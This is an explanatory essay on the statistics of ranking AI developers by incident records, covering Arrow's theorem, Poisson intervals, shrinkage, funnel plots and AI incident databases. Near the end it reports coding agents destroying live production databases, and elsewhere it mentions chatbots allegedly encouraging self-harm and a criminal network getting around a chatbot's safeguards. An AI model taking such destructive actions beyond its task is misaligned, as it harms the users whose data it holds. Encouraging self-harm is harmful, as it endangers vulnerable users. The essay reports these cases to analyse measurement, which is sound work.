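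C affects the comparison because its test score lies between those of A and B, which gives B an extra point over A. A different newcomer could have the opposite effect. Suppose C leaves and developer F joins with 50 incidents and a test score of 50. F lies between A and B on incidents, so A now has 7 points and B has 6. A therefore ranks as riskier than B, even though neither has changed.

The builder of an AI developer index decides which developers to include, and small companies enter and leave the list often. Min-max scores change only if the highest or lowest value on an indicator changes. C has neither the highest nor the lowest value on any indicator, so removing it does not change the other developers' min-max scores.

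The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem comes from the theory of voting. To apply it here, treat the indicators as voters and the developers as candidates. With at least three developers and two indicators, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent order for any set of rankings.
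- If every indicator ranks one developer above another, the final order does too.
- No single indicator always decides the final order.
- The final order of two developers depends only on how the indicators order those two.

Adding up rank points breaks the last condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the example with C and F shows.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order on each indicator. A weighted average of values on fixed scales also uses the size of the differences. It doesn't meet the last condition either, since a larger gap on one indicator can reverse the final order of two developers even if their order on every indicator stays the same. But it avoids the problem with C and F, because A's and B's composites depend only on their own results. The builder then has to decide how many incidents are equivalent to a point on the hazard test.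 With ranks, the builder doesn't set this equivalence directly, and it depends on which developers are on the list.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) uses Arrow's theorem to analyse AI leaderboards. It distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which combine numerical scores, from ordinal ones, which combine rankings. In experiments on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the overall ranking was more sensitive to irrelevant changes when the tasks disagreed more about which models were better. This is a problem for composites of developers, because a builder who includes incidents, safeguards and company policies wants indicators that measure different things, and such indicators will often disagree.

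*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 language models on MMLU's world history questions by averaging each model's rank on accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, moved Claude-3-Opus down to fifth, one place behind GPT-3.5. The paper reports such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

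An alternative is to compare developers two at a time and favor the one that does better on most indicators. Adding a third developer can't change the result for a pair, but the results may form a cycle. On questions about formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. No ranking can agree with all three results. Gordienko and colleagues searched over sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

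Cycles are less common than that figure suggests, because it counts a subject if any set of metrics produces a cycle. Across many combinations of models, metrics and subjects, majority comparisons gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. Consistency depended on how alike the metrics were. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. An index that combines an incident record with a hazard test and a review of company policy is closer to the second case.

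When no consistent order exists, *Beyond Arrow* recommends checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, the builder can publish a shortlist of the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. An index of developers could do the same and leave the shortlisted developers unranked.

A majority ranking can be consistent and still be uninformative. If the three indicators are the count, the rate and the test score of the five invented developers, the rate and the test score cancel out because they rank every pair in opposite orders. The count therefore determines all ten comparisons, and the majority order is A, B, C, D, E. This ranking has no cycles, but it is the same as the order by count.

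### Small counts and chance

Ranks limit the effect of one extreme value, but they can still change by chance. Suppose E's true rate is 0.10 per million, the same as C's observed rate, which gives an average of half an incident per period. If incidents occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and E would have no incidents with probability 61%, one with probability 30%, and two or more with probability 9%. With no incidents, E would have the lowest rate of the five. With one, it would tie with D for the highest, and with two or more, it would have the highest rate alone. E could therefore move from the bottom of the order to the top without its product becoming any more dangerous.

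A confidence interval shows how uncertain a rate is. For *n* incidents, a standard 95% interval for the expected number of incidents uses the chi-square distribution, in a form that Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, also discuss:

- lower limit: half the 2.5th percentile of chi-square with 2*n* degrees of freedom
- upper limit: half the 97.5th percentile of chi-square with 2*n* + 2 degrees of freedom

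For E's two incidents, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing by five million users gives a rate between about 0.05 and 1.4 per million. The lower end is close to B's observed rate, and the upper end is almost 30 times as high.

| Developer | Incidents | Rate per million users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| B | 20 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| C | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
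| D | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| E | 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 to 1.44 |

Only one of the ten pairs of developers, A and B, has rates that clearly differ by more than chance. B and D are borderline, as are B and E. If B and E had the same true rate, E would have at least two of their 22 combined incidents about 3% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 2.5% in each direction. E's rate is eight times B's and A's is only 2.4 times B's, but the evidence that A and B differ is much stronger because they have 140 incidents between them.

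Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent, but one faulty update can harm several people on the same day. If E's two incidents had the same cause, the estimate of E's rate is based on only one independent event. The intervals also assume that the recorded counts are complete, so they don't allow for differences in reporting.

### Shrinkage

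A builder who has to publish one rate per developer can reduce the noise by pulling uncertain rates towards the group average. The usual method for counts is the gamma-Poisson model. It starts with a gamma distribution, which describes what rates the builder considers plausible before seeing a particular developer's record. For the invented developers, take a distribution that is equivalent to having already seen 5 incidents among 50 million users. Its average is 0.10, close to the 0.102 that all five developers have together (156 incidents among 1,525 million users). The shrunken rate is then

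(incidents + 5) / (users in millions + 50)

This gives 7/55 = 0.127 for E and 9/70 = 0.129 for D. E's rate falls by more than two-thirds, to slightly below D's.

| Developer | Observed rate | Weight on own record | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 95% | 0.119 |
| B | 0.05 | 89% | 0.056 |
| C | 0.10 | 67% | 0.100 |
| D | 0.20 | 29% | 0.129 |
| E | 0.40 | 9% | 0.127 |

Each shrunken rate in the third column is a weighted average of the developer's own rate and the group average of 0.10. The weight on the developer's own rate grows with its number of users, so A's rate barely changes, while E's comes almost entirely from the group average.

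D's new lead over E means very little. The 95% intervals are now 0.06 to 0.23 for D and 0.05 to 0.24 for E, so the two are about equally likely to have the higher true rate. The order also depends on the strength of the starting assumption. If the builder keeps the average at 0.10 but gives it the weight of fewer than 40 million users instead of 50 million, E stays ahead of D. Normally the builder would estimate this strength from how much rates vary between developers, but five developers are too few to estimate it well.

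Shrinkage assumes that the developers are broadly similar before their records are taken into account. This might be reasonable for five companies selling similar chatbots, but it is much less so if E sells a product with no safeguards, because the method would make a dangerous product look typical until enough people had been harmed to outweigh the assumption. A builder who knows about such a difference should put E in a separate group or include safeguards in the model.

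Min-max scaling can also undo the benefit of shrinkage. The observed rates span 0.35 per million and the shrunken rates only 0.073, but min-max scaling stretches both to the range 0 to 1. Combining the stretched shrunken rates with the test scores puts A first with 0.73 and E last with 0.49, although E shared first place before shrinkage. Keeping the rates close together requires a fixed scale.

### League tables of hospitals and schools

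Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League tables and their limitations*, examined these problems in rankings of British schools, Scottish health boards and New York heart surgeons. They argue that anyone who publishes such a ranking should also publish an interval for each rank. To calculate the intervals, a computer draws a true rate for each institution from the distribution of its plausible values, ranks the institutions, and repeats this thousands of times. An institution's interval is the middle 95% of the ranks it receives.

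They applied this to teenage conception rates in Scottish health board areas. The intervals were so wide that the most they could conclude was that one board was in the lowest quarter, two were in the lower half and four were in the top half. Shrinkage made the estimated rates more accurate but the ranks even less certain, because it brings the estimates closer together, so a smaller error can change their order.

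The New York data covered deaths after bypass surgery between 1990 and 1992. To adjust for how ill each surgeon's patients were, the state divided the surgeon's observed death rate by the rate expected for those patients, then multiplied the result by the state average of 2.99%. One surgeon had an observed rate of 2.11% and an expected rate of 4.11%, so the adjusted rate was 1.54%. An index of AI developers would need a similar adjustment if one company's users were more vulnerable than another's.

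Goldstein and Spiegelhalter looked at the first 17 of the 87 surgeons that the state named. The surgeon with the highest adjusted rate, 5.45%, had performed 222 operations, and the 95% interval of 2.90% to 9.32% included the state average. The next two, at 5.14% and 5.02%, had performed more operations (636 and 478), and their intervals were entirely above the average. The evidence was therefore weaker against the surgeon with the highest rate than against the next two, just as E has the highest incident rate but not the best-established one. Shrinkage reduced the number of surgeons whose interval excluded the average from three (two above and one below) to one.

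For schools, the study used exam results from 325 institutions and adjusted for pupils' earlier grades. In a random sample of 75 schools, about two-thirds of the possible pairs could not be told apart on their adjusted results. These schools had far more data than a developer with two incidents. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter conclude that a ranking can help identify institutions at the extremes for further study but shouldn't be treated as a verdict on any of them.

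They also warn about changes from year to year. An institution that ranks near the bottom partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time even if it changes nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. Many AI indices appear at least once a year, so a company that follows a bad score with a new safety programme may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter came to a similar view. They describe ranks as extremely unreliable summaries of performance and warn that comparisons may unfairly penalise or credit clinics with few cases. In the invented table, the developers with few cases are D and E.

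### Funnel plots

David Spiegelhalter's *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004) proposes a chart that shows which institutions stand out without ranking them. Each institution is a point, with its result on the vertical axis and a measure of precision, such as the expected number of events, on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the target, often the group average. Curved limits above and below the line show how far from the target an institution could be by chance. The limits are far apart where there is little data and move closer together as the data increase, which gives the chart its funnel shape. *Benchmarking survival outcomes* describes funnel plots as the standard approach to evaluating quality of care.

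Charts usually have 95% limits, which serve as an alarm, and 99.8% limits, which call for action. At the group's rate of 0.102 incidents per million, the invented developers would have these counts:

| Developer | Expected incidents | Observed incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 102.3 | 120 |
| B | 40.9 | 20 |
| C | 10.2 | 10 |
| D | 2.0 | 4 |
| E | 0.5 | 2 |

Only B falls outside the limits. It has about half the expected number of incidents, which is below even the 99.8% limit. E's rate is nearly four times the group's, but E would need three incidents to cross the upper 95% limit.

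Staying inside the limits is weak evidence that a small developer is safe, so we can't yet tell whether E is. If E's true rate were twice the group's, it would have three or more incidents only about 8% of the time, and the chart would usually miss the problem.

The limits are also less accurate when counts are small. Seaton and Manktelow calculated how often an institution that is exactly on target would fall outside them. Such an institution should exceed a 95% upper limit 2.5% of the time. For expected counts from 1 to 50, the median rate was 1.2% with limits from the chi-square formula above, 3.0% with a normal approximation, and 2.0% with limits taken directly from the Poisson distribution. The chi-square formula was least accurate at the lower limit. With one expected event, an institution has no events 37% of the time, and the formula classes every such case as unusually good. Seaton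 and Manktelow therefore recommend limits taken directly from the Poisson distribution, which are used here for the five developers. The chi-square formula is still suitable for its original purpose, estimating a developer's true rate from its count.

With so few developers, the group average is a poor target. A has 77% of all the incidents, so the average is largely A's own rate, and A looks normal partly because the chart compares it with itself. The other four developers together have 36 incidents among 525 million users, or 0.069 per million. A's rate is 1.75 times as high, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A funnel plot of the AI industry would have the same weakness if one company had most of the users. Comparing each developer with all the others combined would avoid it.

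Rates also differ for reasons other than chance. A developer's users may be younger or use the product for riskier tasks, and adding more users doesn't make such differences disappear. Spiegelhalter's later work for the British health service allows for this by widening the limits. According to REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, the sides of the funnel then become nearly parallel at high volumes.

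This can change the one clear result in the chart. If chance is the only source of variation, B's count is 3.3 standard deviations below the expected number. If unmeasured differences between developers also typically move their rates by 20% in either direction, the count is only 2.0 standard deviations below, which is just outside the 95% limit and well inside the 99.8% limit.

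## Incident databases: what a developer's count contains

The incident counts for the five invented developers were free of error because every incident was recorded and had a single known developer. Real counts come mostly from news reports, and how people and programs turn those reports into database entries can raise or lower a company's total.

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Sean McGregor, started work on it in 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

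### From news report to entry

Members of the public and experts submit reports (articles, court filings and other sources) to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each report describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, and whether anyone was harmed or nearly harmed. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

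These rules already affect a developer's count. The editors treat a robot's dangerous movement as a near harm if it continues until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. They normally classify a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on as an "issue", which is a separate category.

Editors attach later articles about an event to its existing entry, and a lawsuit or a regulator's response doesn't create a new incident. Adding a separate count of lawsuits to a composite score therefore brings back double counting the editors removed. Counting reports instead of incidents would mostly measure publicity. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, an average of about five each. Many entries have one report, while the entry on the 2025 shooting at Florida State University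 has 46. Victims' families allege that ChatGPT helped the accused man plan the attack, and OpenAI denies responsibility.

Even after merging, entries differ in size. One covers scammers who used a cloned voice to extort $13,000 from a Washington man. Another covers North Korean workers who have reportedly used AI-generated identities since 2021 to get jobs at Western companies. The guide also allows entries for both a whole campaign and single events within it, when both are useful to readers. That makes sense for an archive, but someone who builds a score by adding up entries will count some events twice.

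Finally, the editors record who was involved. The *developer* built, trained or supplied the AI system. The *deployer* operated it or chose to use it in the setting where the harm occurred. Other fields name the harmed party and the system itself. One incident can name several companies in the same role. A 2026 complaint alleges that petrol stations in California used pricing software from Kalibrate to keep prices high. The AI Incident Database's *Software developers* page lists Kalibrate as the developer and at least ten named deployers, including Walmart and BP, so this incident adds one to the count of each. Company counts therefore add up to more than the number of incidents.

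Counting one incident against several developers can also hide differences between them. A NewsGuard audit found that ten major chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian propaganda network 33% of the time. The database entry lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the developers, and one incident is added to each company's count regardless of how often its own chatbot repeated the claims.

### The OECD's automated monitor

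The OECD runs a larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to select and sort events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same story into one event. The monitor uses outlets that the OECD considers reputable and international.

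A language model then classifies the event as an incident, if harm occurred, or a hazard, if harm plausibly could occur. It classed the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard, for example, and the OECD publishes the model's reasoning with the entry. In September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards combined. Quoting that total as a number of harms would include events in which no harm occurred.

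Even without the hazards, the monitor records far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI puts the monitor's six-month average at 326 incidents a month as of January 2026, with a peak of 435. The AI Incident Database has 362 incidents for 2025, or about 30 a month. Both collections start from the news, so the elevenfold gap shows how much the count depends on the method of selection.

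The monitor is harder to use for comparing developers, though. The search that Stanford HAI used for its chart has filters for industries, types of harm and harmed groups, but none for developers. A keyword search for a company's name would also return articles that mention it only in passing. The OECD's *Event Registry data* page describes a different method for the period before November 2024, so a rise in one company's incidents across that date could come partly from the change in method.

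### What the yearly totals count

The total of 362 for 2025 isn't final. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for the same year in the same database. Stanford HAI notes that the totals, including those for past years, keep changing as editors add older events.

No full-year figure for 2026 exists yet, but Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, publishes a count of new entries every three months in *AI Incident Roundup*. The count was 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026), 109 for February to April, and 148 for May to July. The nine-month total of 365 new entries is slightly more than the number of incidents dated to all of 2025.

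These are dates of entry, and the events may be years older. The batch from May to July includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021 and at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, a tenth of the total for a country with fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country or involved a company. At least six entries in the same batch concern the robotaxi company Waymo. A ranking based on those three months would make Waymo look worse partly because Atherton had been collecting reports about driverless vehicles.

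News coverage of AI harm is uneven. Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that published reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others shrink or come and go. A developer whose product causes a kind of harm that gets little coverage will have fewer recorded incidents for that reason alone.

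Stanford HAI adds that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. This makes comparisons between American and Chinese developers especially weak. If the database recorded half the incidents involving an American chatbot and a tenth of those involving a Chinese one, the two would have equal counts when the Chinese chatbot had caused five times as many incidents. The probability that an incident gets noticed and recorded is called the reporting propensity, and nobody has measured it for any AI developer. Dividing each count by the number of users wouldn't remove the problem, because the count would still leave out the unrecorded incidents.

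### Developer, deployer and platform

Booth's article describes a problem with attributing incidents to Meta. Atherton says that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, the reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool that produced the fake video or voice. Everyone who saw the advertisement knows which platform it ran on, but the victim usually can't find out which program made it.

Meta may still bear some responsibility. Booth cites a Reuters report that the company had projected that 10% of its revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the figure rough and overly inclusive. A count of scams on Facebook could reasonably indicate how well Meta polices advertising, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Meta's own AI models are safe, which is what most readers would expect an index of AI developers to measure.

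The line between developer and deployer isn't always clear for chatbots either. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists the company as both developer and deployer in the Florida State University shooting, but only as developer in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a lawyer submitted a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In both incidents, someone typed questions into ChatGPT. The editors may have had good reasons for the difference, since the Florida allegation is that OpenAI failed to act on what it could see. But a score based only on incidents that list OpenAI as deployer would include the shooting and leave out the court filing.

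The same page also lists incidents in which OpenAI was a harmed party. One involved a criminal network that allegedly used stolen credentials to get around safeguards and make fake intimate images of celebrities. Counting every entry that mentions OpenAI would add such cases to its record.

Atherton and McGregor warn that the counts on these pages reflect current tagging practice and may change when editors clean up old entries. A company's total could therefore fall from one edition of an index to the next without any change in its products.

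### The unknown half

The best-known breakdown by developer comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. OpenAI and Meta have the highest shares in the tracker, at 14% and 10%, and it lists the developers as unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

The two company figures are shares of the incidents since 2015 in which the developer was one of the ten most frequently reported, not of all incidents. OpenAI's share of all incidents must be smaller than 14% if developers outside those ten had any.

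The tracker's page doesn't show whether "unknown" is one of the ten. If it isn't, the eight companies below Meta share 76%, an average of 9.5% each, which would put nearly all of them level with Meta. If "unknown" is one of the ten and has about 48%, the other seven share 28%, an average of 4% each. This is more believable, so the calculations below assume it. The percentages come from an older version of the tracker, and no updated ones have replaced them.

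Out of 100 incidents with those shares, 14 would involve OpenAI, 10 Meta and 48 an unknown developer. In this example, 2 of the remaining 28 involve an invented company, Developer X, which sells a voice-cloning tool. The table shows how the counts change under different assumptions about who built the systems in the 48 unknown cases.

| Assumption about the 48 unknown | OpenAI | Meta | Developer X |
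|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| Shared in proportion to known incidents | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| 8 to Meta, 2 to OpenAI, 38 to others | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| 20 to Developer X, 5 to OpenAI, 3 to Meta, 20 to others | 19 | 13 | 22 |

Meta's count would exceed OpenAI's if Meta built five more of the systems whose developer is unknown than OpenAI did. Developer X would need 13 more than OpenAI, about a quarter of the unknown incidents. Without any assumption about who built these systems, OpenAI's true count could be anywhere from 14 to 62 and Meta's from 10 to 58.

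Sharing the unknown incidents among developers in proportion to their known counts keeps the order the same, and readers who ignore those incidents implicitly do this. It's probably wrong, because some products are much easier to identify than others. A chat log usually shows which chatbot produced it, but a fake video has no obvious sign of which program made it. According to the tracker's page on trends, also by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems for generating video, voice and images now account for around half of reported incidents. The AI Incident Database has a separate page for "unknown generative AI tools", which includes a fake video of Guernsey's chief minister promoting an investment scam. Chatbot makers like OpenAI probably have most of their recorded incidents attributed to them, while makers of cloning tools probably have very few of theirs attributed.

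The unknown share is unstable. Booth puts it at more than a third for incidents since 2023, a different period from the tracker's. Under the 2026 guide, editors also check that entries contain no routine "Unknown" tags. If they remove these tags from old entries, the unknown share will fall without anyone having identified another developer.

### A published ranking

Surfshark's *A third of all AI incidents since 2010 linked to 5 companies* (2023) ranks companies by their number of incidents in the AI Incident Database up to June 2023. Facebook had 48, Tesla 40, OpenAI 39, Google 33 and Amazon 24. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, left out incidents in which a company was only a victim, and cautioned that involvement doesn't mean the company directly caused the harm.

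The ranking combines developers with deployers and covers very different products. Tesla's incidents include a car that reportedly failed to yield to a pedestrian, while Facebook's include an algorithm that allegedly favoured younger men when showing advertisements for manual jobs. Facebook's yearly count peaked at 13 in 2020, before the current generation of chatbots existed. Any total that goes back to 2015, as the MIT breakdown does, still includes those cases, so a high number for Meta may reflect its old advertising systems more than its present language models.

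Chance could also explain much of the ranking. If Facebook and Tesla had the same expected count and their incidents were independent, their counts would still differ by at least eight about 45% of the time. The gap of one between Tesla and OpenAI is uninformative. The table also isn't adjusted for exposure, which is an even bigger problem when one company sells cars and another runs a social network.

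### Whether people agree on severity

Someone building a composite score might weight incidents by severity, so that a fake celebrity endorsement doesn't count as much as a death. This works only if different people would rate the same incident similarly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested that agreement on a small scale.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents, one from each of the tracker's seven risk categories and a second from each of the three most common. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten types of harm and classified the cause, the risk category and subcategory, and the risk level under the EU's AI Act, which runs from minimal to unacceptable. They followed the same instructions as the tracker's language model and used no outside information. They then discussed their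 differences and agreed on one label for each rating.

The study measured agreement on severity and on the AI Act's levels with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic for ratings that have an order. It squares the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. It then compares the result with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement if the ratings were paired at random)

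Suppose one reviewer rates four incidents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 2, 2, 4 and 3. The average squared difference between their ratings is 0.75 when compared incident by incident, and 2 when every rating by one reviewer is paired with every rating by the other. Kappa is 1 − 0.75/2 = 0.63. If the second reviewer had rated the first incident 4 instead of 2, kappa would drop to −0.10, because squaring gives that one large disagreement more weight than all the others combined.

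The two reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels, which count as "fair" and "moderate" on a common scale. On severity, their average squared disagreement was still 69% of what randomly pairing their ratings would give.

A severity-weighted score built on ratings like these would be unreliable, especially for developers with few incidents. Suppose a minor incident counts for 1 point, a moderate one for 3 and a severe one for 10. Developer D has four minor incidents, and Developer E has one minor and one moderate, so both score 4. If another reviewer rates E's moderate incident as severe, E's score rises to 11.

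Averaging ratings from more reviewers would make them more reliable. If kappa is read as the reliability of one reviewer's ratings, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.47 for the average of two reviewers and 0.80 for the average of nine. Disagreements also tend to cancel out for a developer with 120 incidents. They won't cancel out if reviewers consistently judge one kind of harm more harshly than another, such as psychological harm from chatbots more harshly than money lost to scams, because developers differ in the kinds of harm their products cause.

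The kappa of 0.31 is imprecise because its 100 ratings come from only ten incidents. Kappa can also be low when most ratings are identical, which may have happened here if many of the ten harm types didn't apply to a given incident. The AI Act's levels had only ten ratings, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

The study then tested eight language models against the consensus labels. Four were Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which the tracker currently uses), two were Google's (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), and the other two were Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. On severity, cause and risk category, several agreed with the consensus at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. Four of the eight had a negative kappa on the AI Act's levels, meaning they agreed with the consensus less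 than chance would predict. The researchers had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level on all five classifications.

This is weaker evidence for automated rating than it sounds. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents they tested them on, and plan to hold back other incidents for a later check. The comparison also favours the models, because their score is agreement with a consensus, whereas the human score is agreement between two reviewers who hadn't yet talked. Each reviewer would probably have agreed more with the consensus than with the other reviewer, since the consensus was partly their own view.

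When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. But Haiku was among the three models that most clearly beat the human level on severity. Such a model could do well in a validation study and still give a developer a different score when rerun. On the tracker's main page, *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative tells readers to treat the tracker's patterns as indicative, which seems right.

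### What the databases are good for

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, where investigators record failures so that others can avoid them. It was never meant for ranking companies. According to the database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI lacks a measure of exposure as reliable as passenger miles.

Breadth makes an incident database more useful for learning from failures. The same collection holds a traffic camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and fake faces that got past a bank's identity checks. An engineer can search it for failures in products like the one they are about to release, and it matters little to them whether the database holds a tenth or a half of all such cases. The records also show how people respond to incidents. *From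 Incidents to Insights* found that an identifiable responsible party isn't always held accountable, and that the response depends on who built the system, who was harmed and how badly.

Two entries from July 2026 contain a practical lesson that a ranking of developers would leave out. A software engineer reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the users in his live database while cleaning up after a test, because the address in the test settings pointed to the live system. Two weeks later, another programmer reported that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had given a live database's address to a tool that expected a disposable copy, and the tool dropped all 22 tables. A table of developers would count one incident each for OpenAI and Anthropic, without showing that both are reasons not to give a coding agent the address of a live database.

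Rankings could make incident records less complete. McGregor argues that companies know the most about their own failures but avoid writing them down, because plaintiffs could obtain the documents in a lawsuit. Existing laws require companies to report only the most serious cases. He wants a blameless culture like aviation's, in which people report failures because they expect reporting to prevent the next one. An index that lowers a company's score for each incident it discloses gives the company's lawyers another reason to object to disclosure.

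## Chatbots and self-harm: estimating a rate without published exposure

Each year, incident databases record a few cases in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged someone to harm themselves. A rise in those cases doesn't show that chatbots have become more dangerous, because every count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting propensity

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in its first year, 100 in every million cause harm, and a database records a tenth of the harms. The database would then contain 100 incidents. Any one of the changes below would double that number.

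| | Conversations (millions) | Harms per million | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| More use | 20 | 100 | 10% | 200 |
| More dangerous chatbot | 10 | 200 | 10% | 200 |
| Better reporting | 10 | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| Much more use, safer chatbot | 40 | 50 | 10% | 200 |

In the last row the count doubles although each conversation is half as risky as before.

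*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the first two quantities from public sources. It tries the method on chatbots and self-harm in the United States, where no company publishes a full count of conversations or harms.

### The monitoring question

The method starts with a question in four parts: a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. In the self-harm study, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and the study compares 2024 with 2025.

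The study counts conversations, so a bad reply counts as a harm even if the user was never injured, and a conversation linked to a death counts no more than any other.

The researcher then estimates harm and exposure for each year, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that US regulators require for driverless cars.
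2. An estimate that combines partial sources and proxies.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure. Mengesha and colleagues left AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies unclassified because most records didn't give the company's size and nobody knows how many attacks failed. Recorded breaches at companies known to be large fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

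When the evidence is good enough, the two trends place the question in one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rising | rising or flat |
| Mitigating | falling or flat | rising |
| Concentrating | rising or flat | falling |
| Receding | falling | falling or flat |

None of these labels measures the amount of harm. Total harm can still grow under the label "mitigating" if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls.

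### Twelve entries and 110,025 harms

Mengesha and colleagues first had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many harmful events each one covered. For 2024, it found two entries covering an estimated two events. For 2025, it found 12 entries covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 events, at least 5,000 times the 2024 count.

Six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual people, and three describe safety tests of chatbots. The other three each combine many cases, and two of those account for nearly all the counted harm.

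The title of *Incident 975* in the AI Incident Database refers to at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm and sexualised minors. CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, the only report attached to the entry, gives the figure of 10,000 for sexualised personas of minors alone. By default, the search script shows the language model only an entry's title, description and named parties, so the model could easily have counted all 10,000 as self-harm chatbots. The entry also names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as developers, so someone building a composite score by adding up harm counts by company could attribute 10,000 to each of them.

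The other is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, which is based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A news report in the database puts this at about 1.2 million people a week, which implies roughly 800 million weekly users.

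The 0.15% figure covers users worldwide and describes what they wrote. It doesn't show how ChatGPT replied, and many of them may have received a good answer. For the monitoring question, the figure measures exposure, but the search counted the entry towards harm. Mengesha and colleagues later use the same figure to estimate exposure, so one sentence from OpenAI contributes to both the numerator and the denominator of their rate.

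Adding up harm counts can seriously distort a comparison of developers, because a developer that measures a problem and publishes the result can look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose a composite score counts 100,000 harms for OpenAI because of its published statement, and five for a rival that has published nothing. Min-max scaling would give OpenAI a 1 and the rival something close to 0, even if the rival's users have just as many conversations about self-harm.

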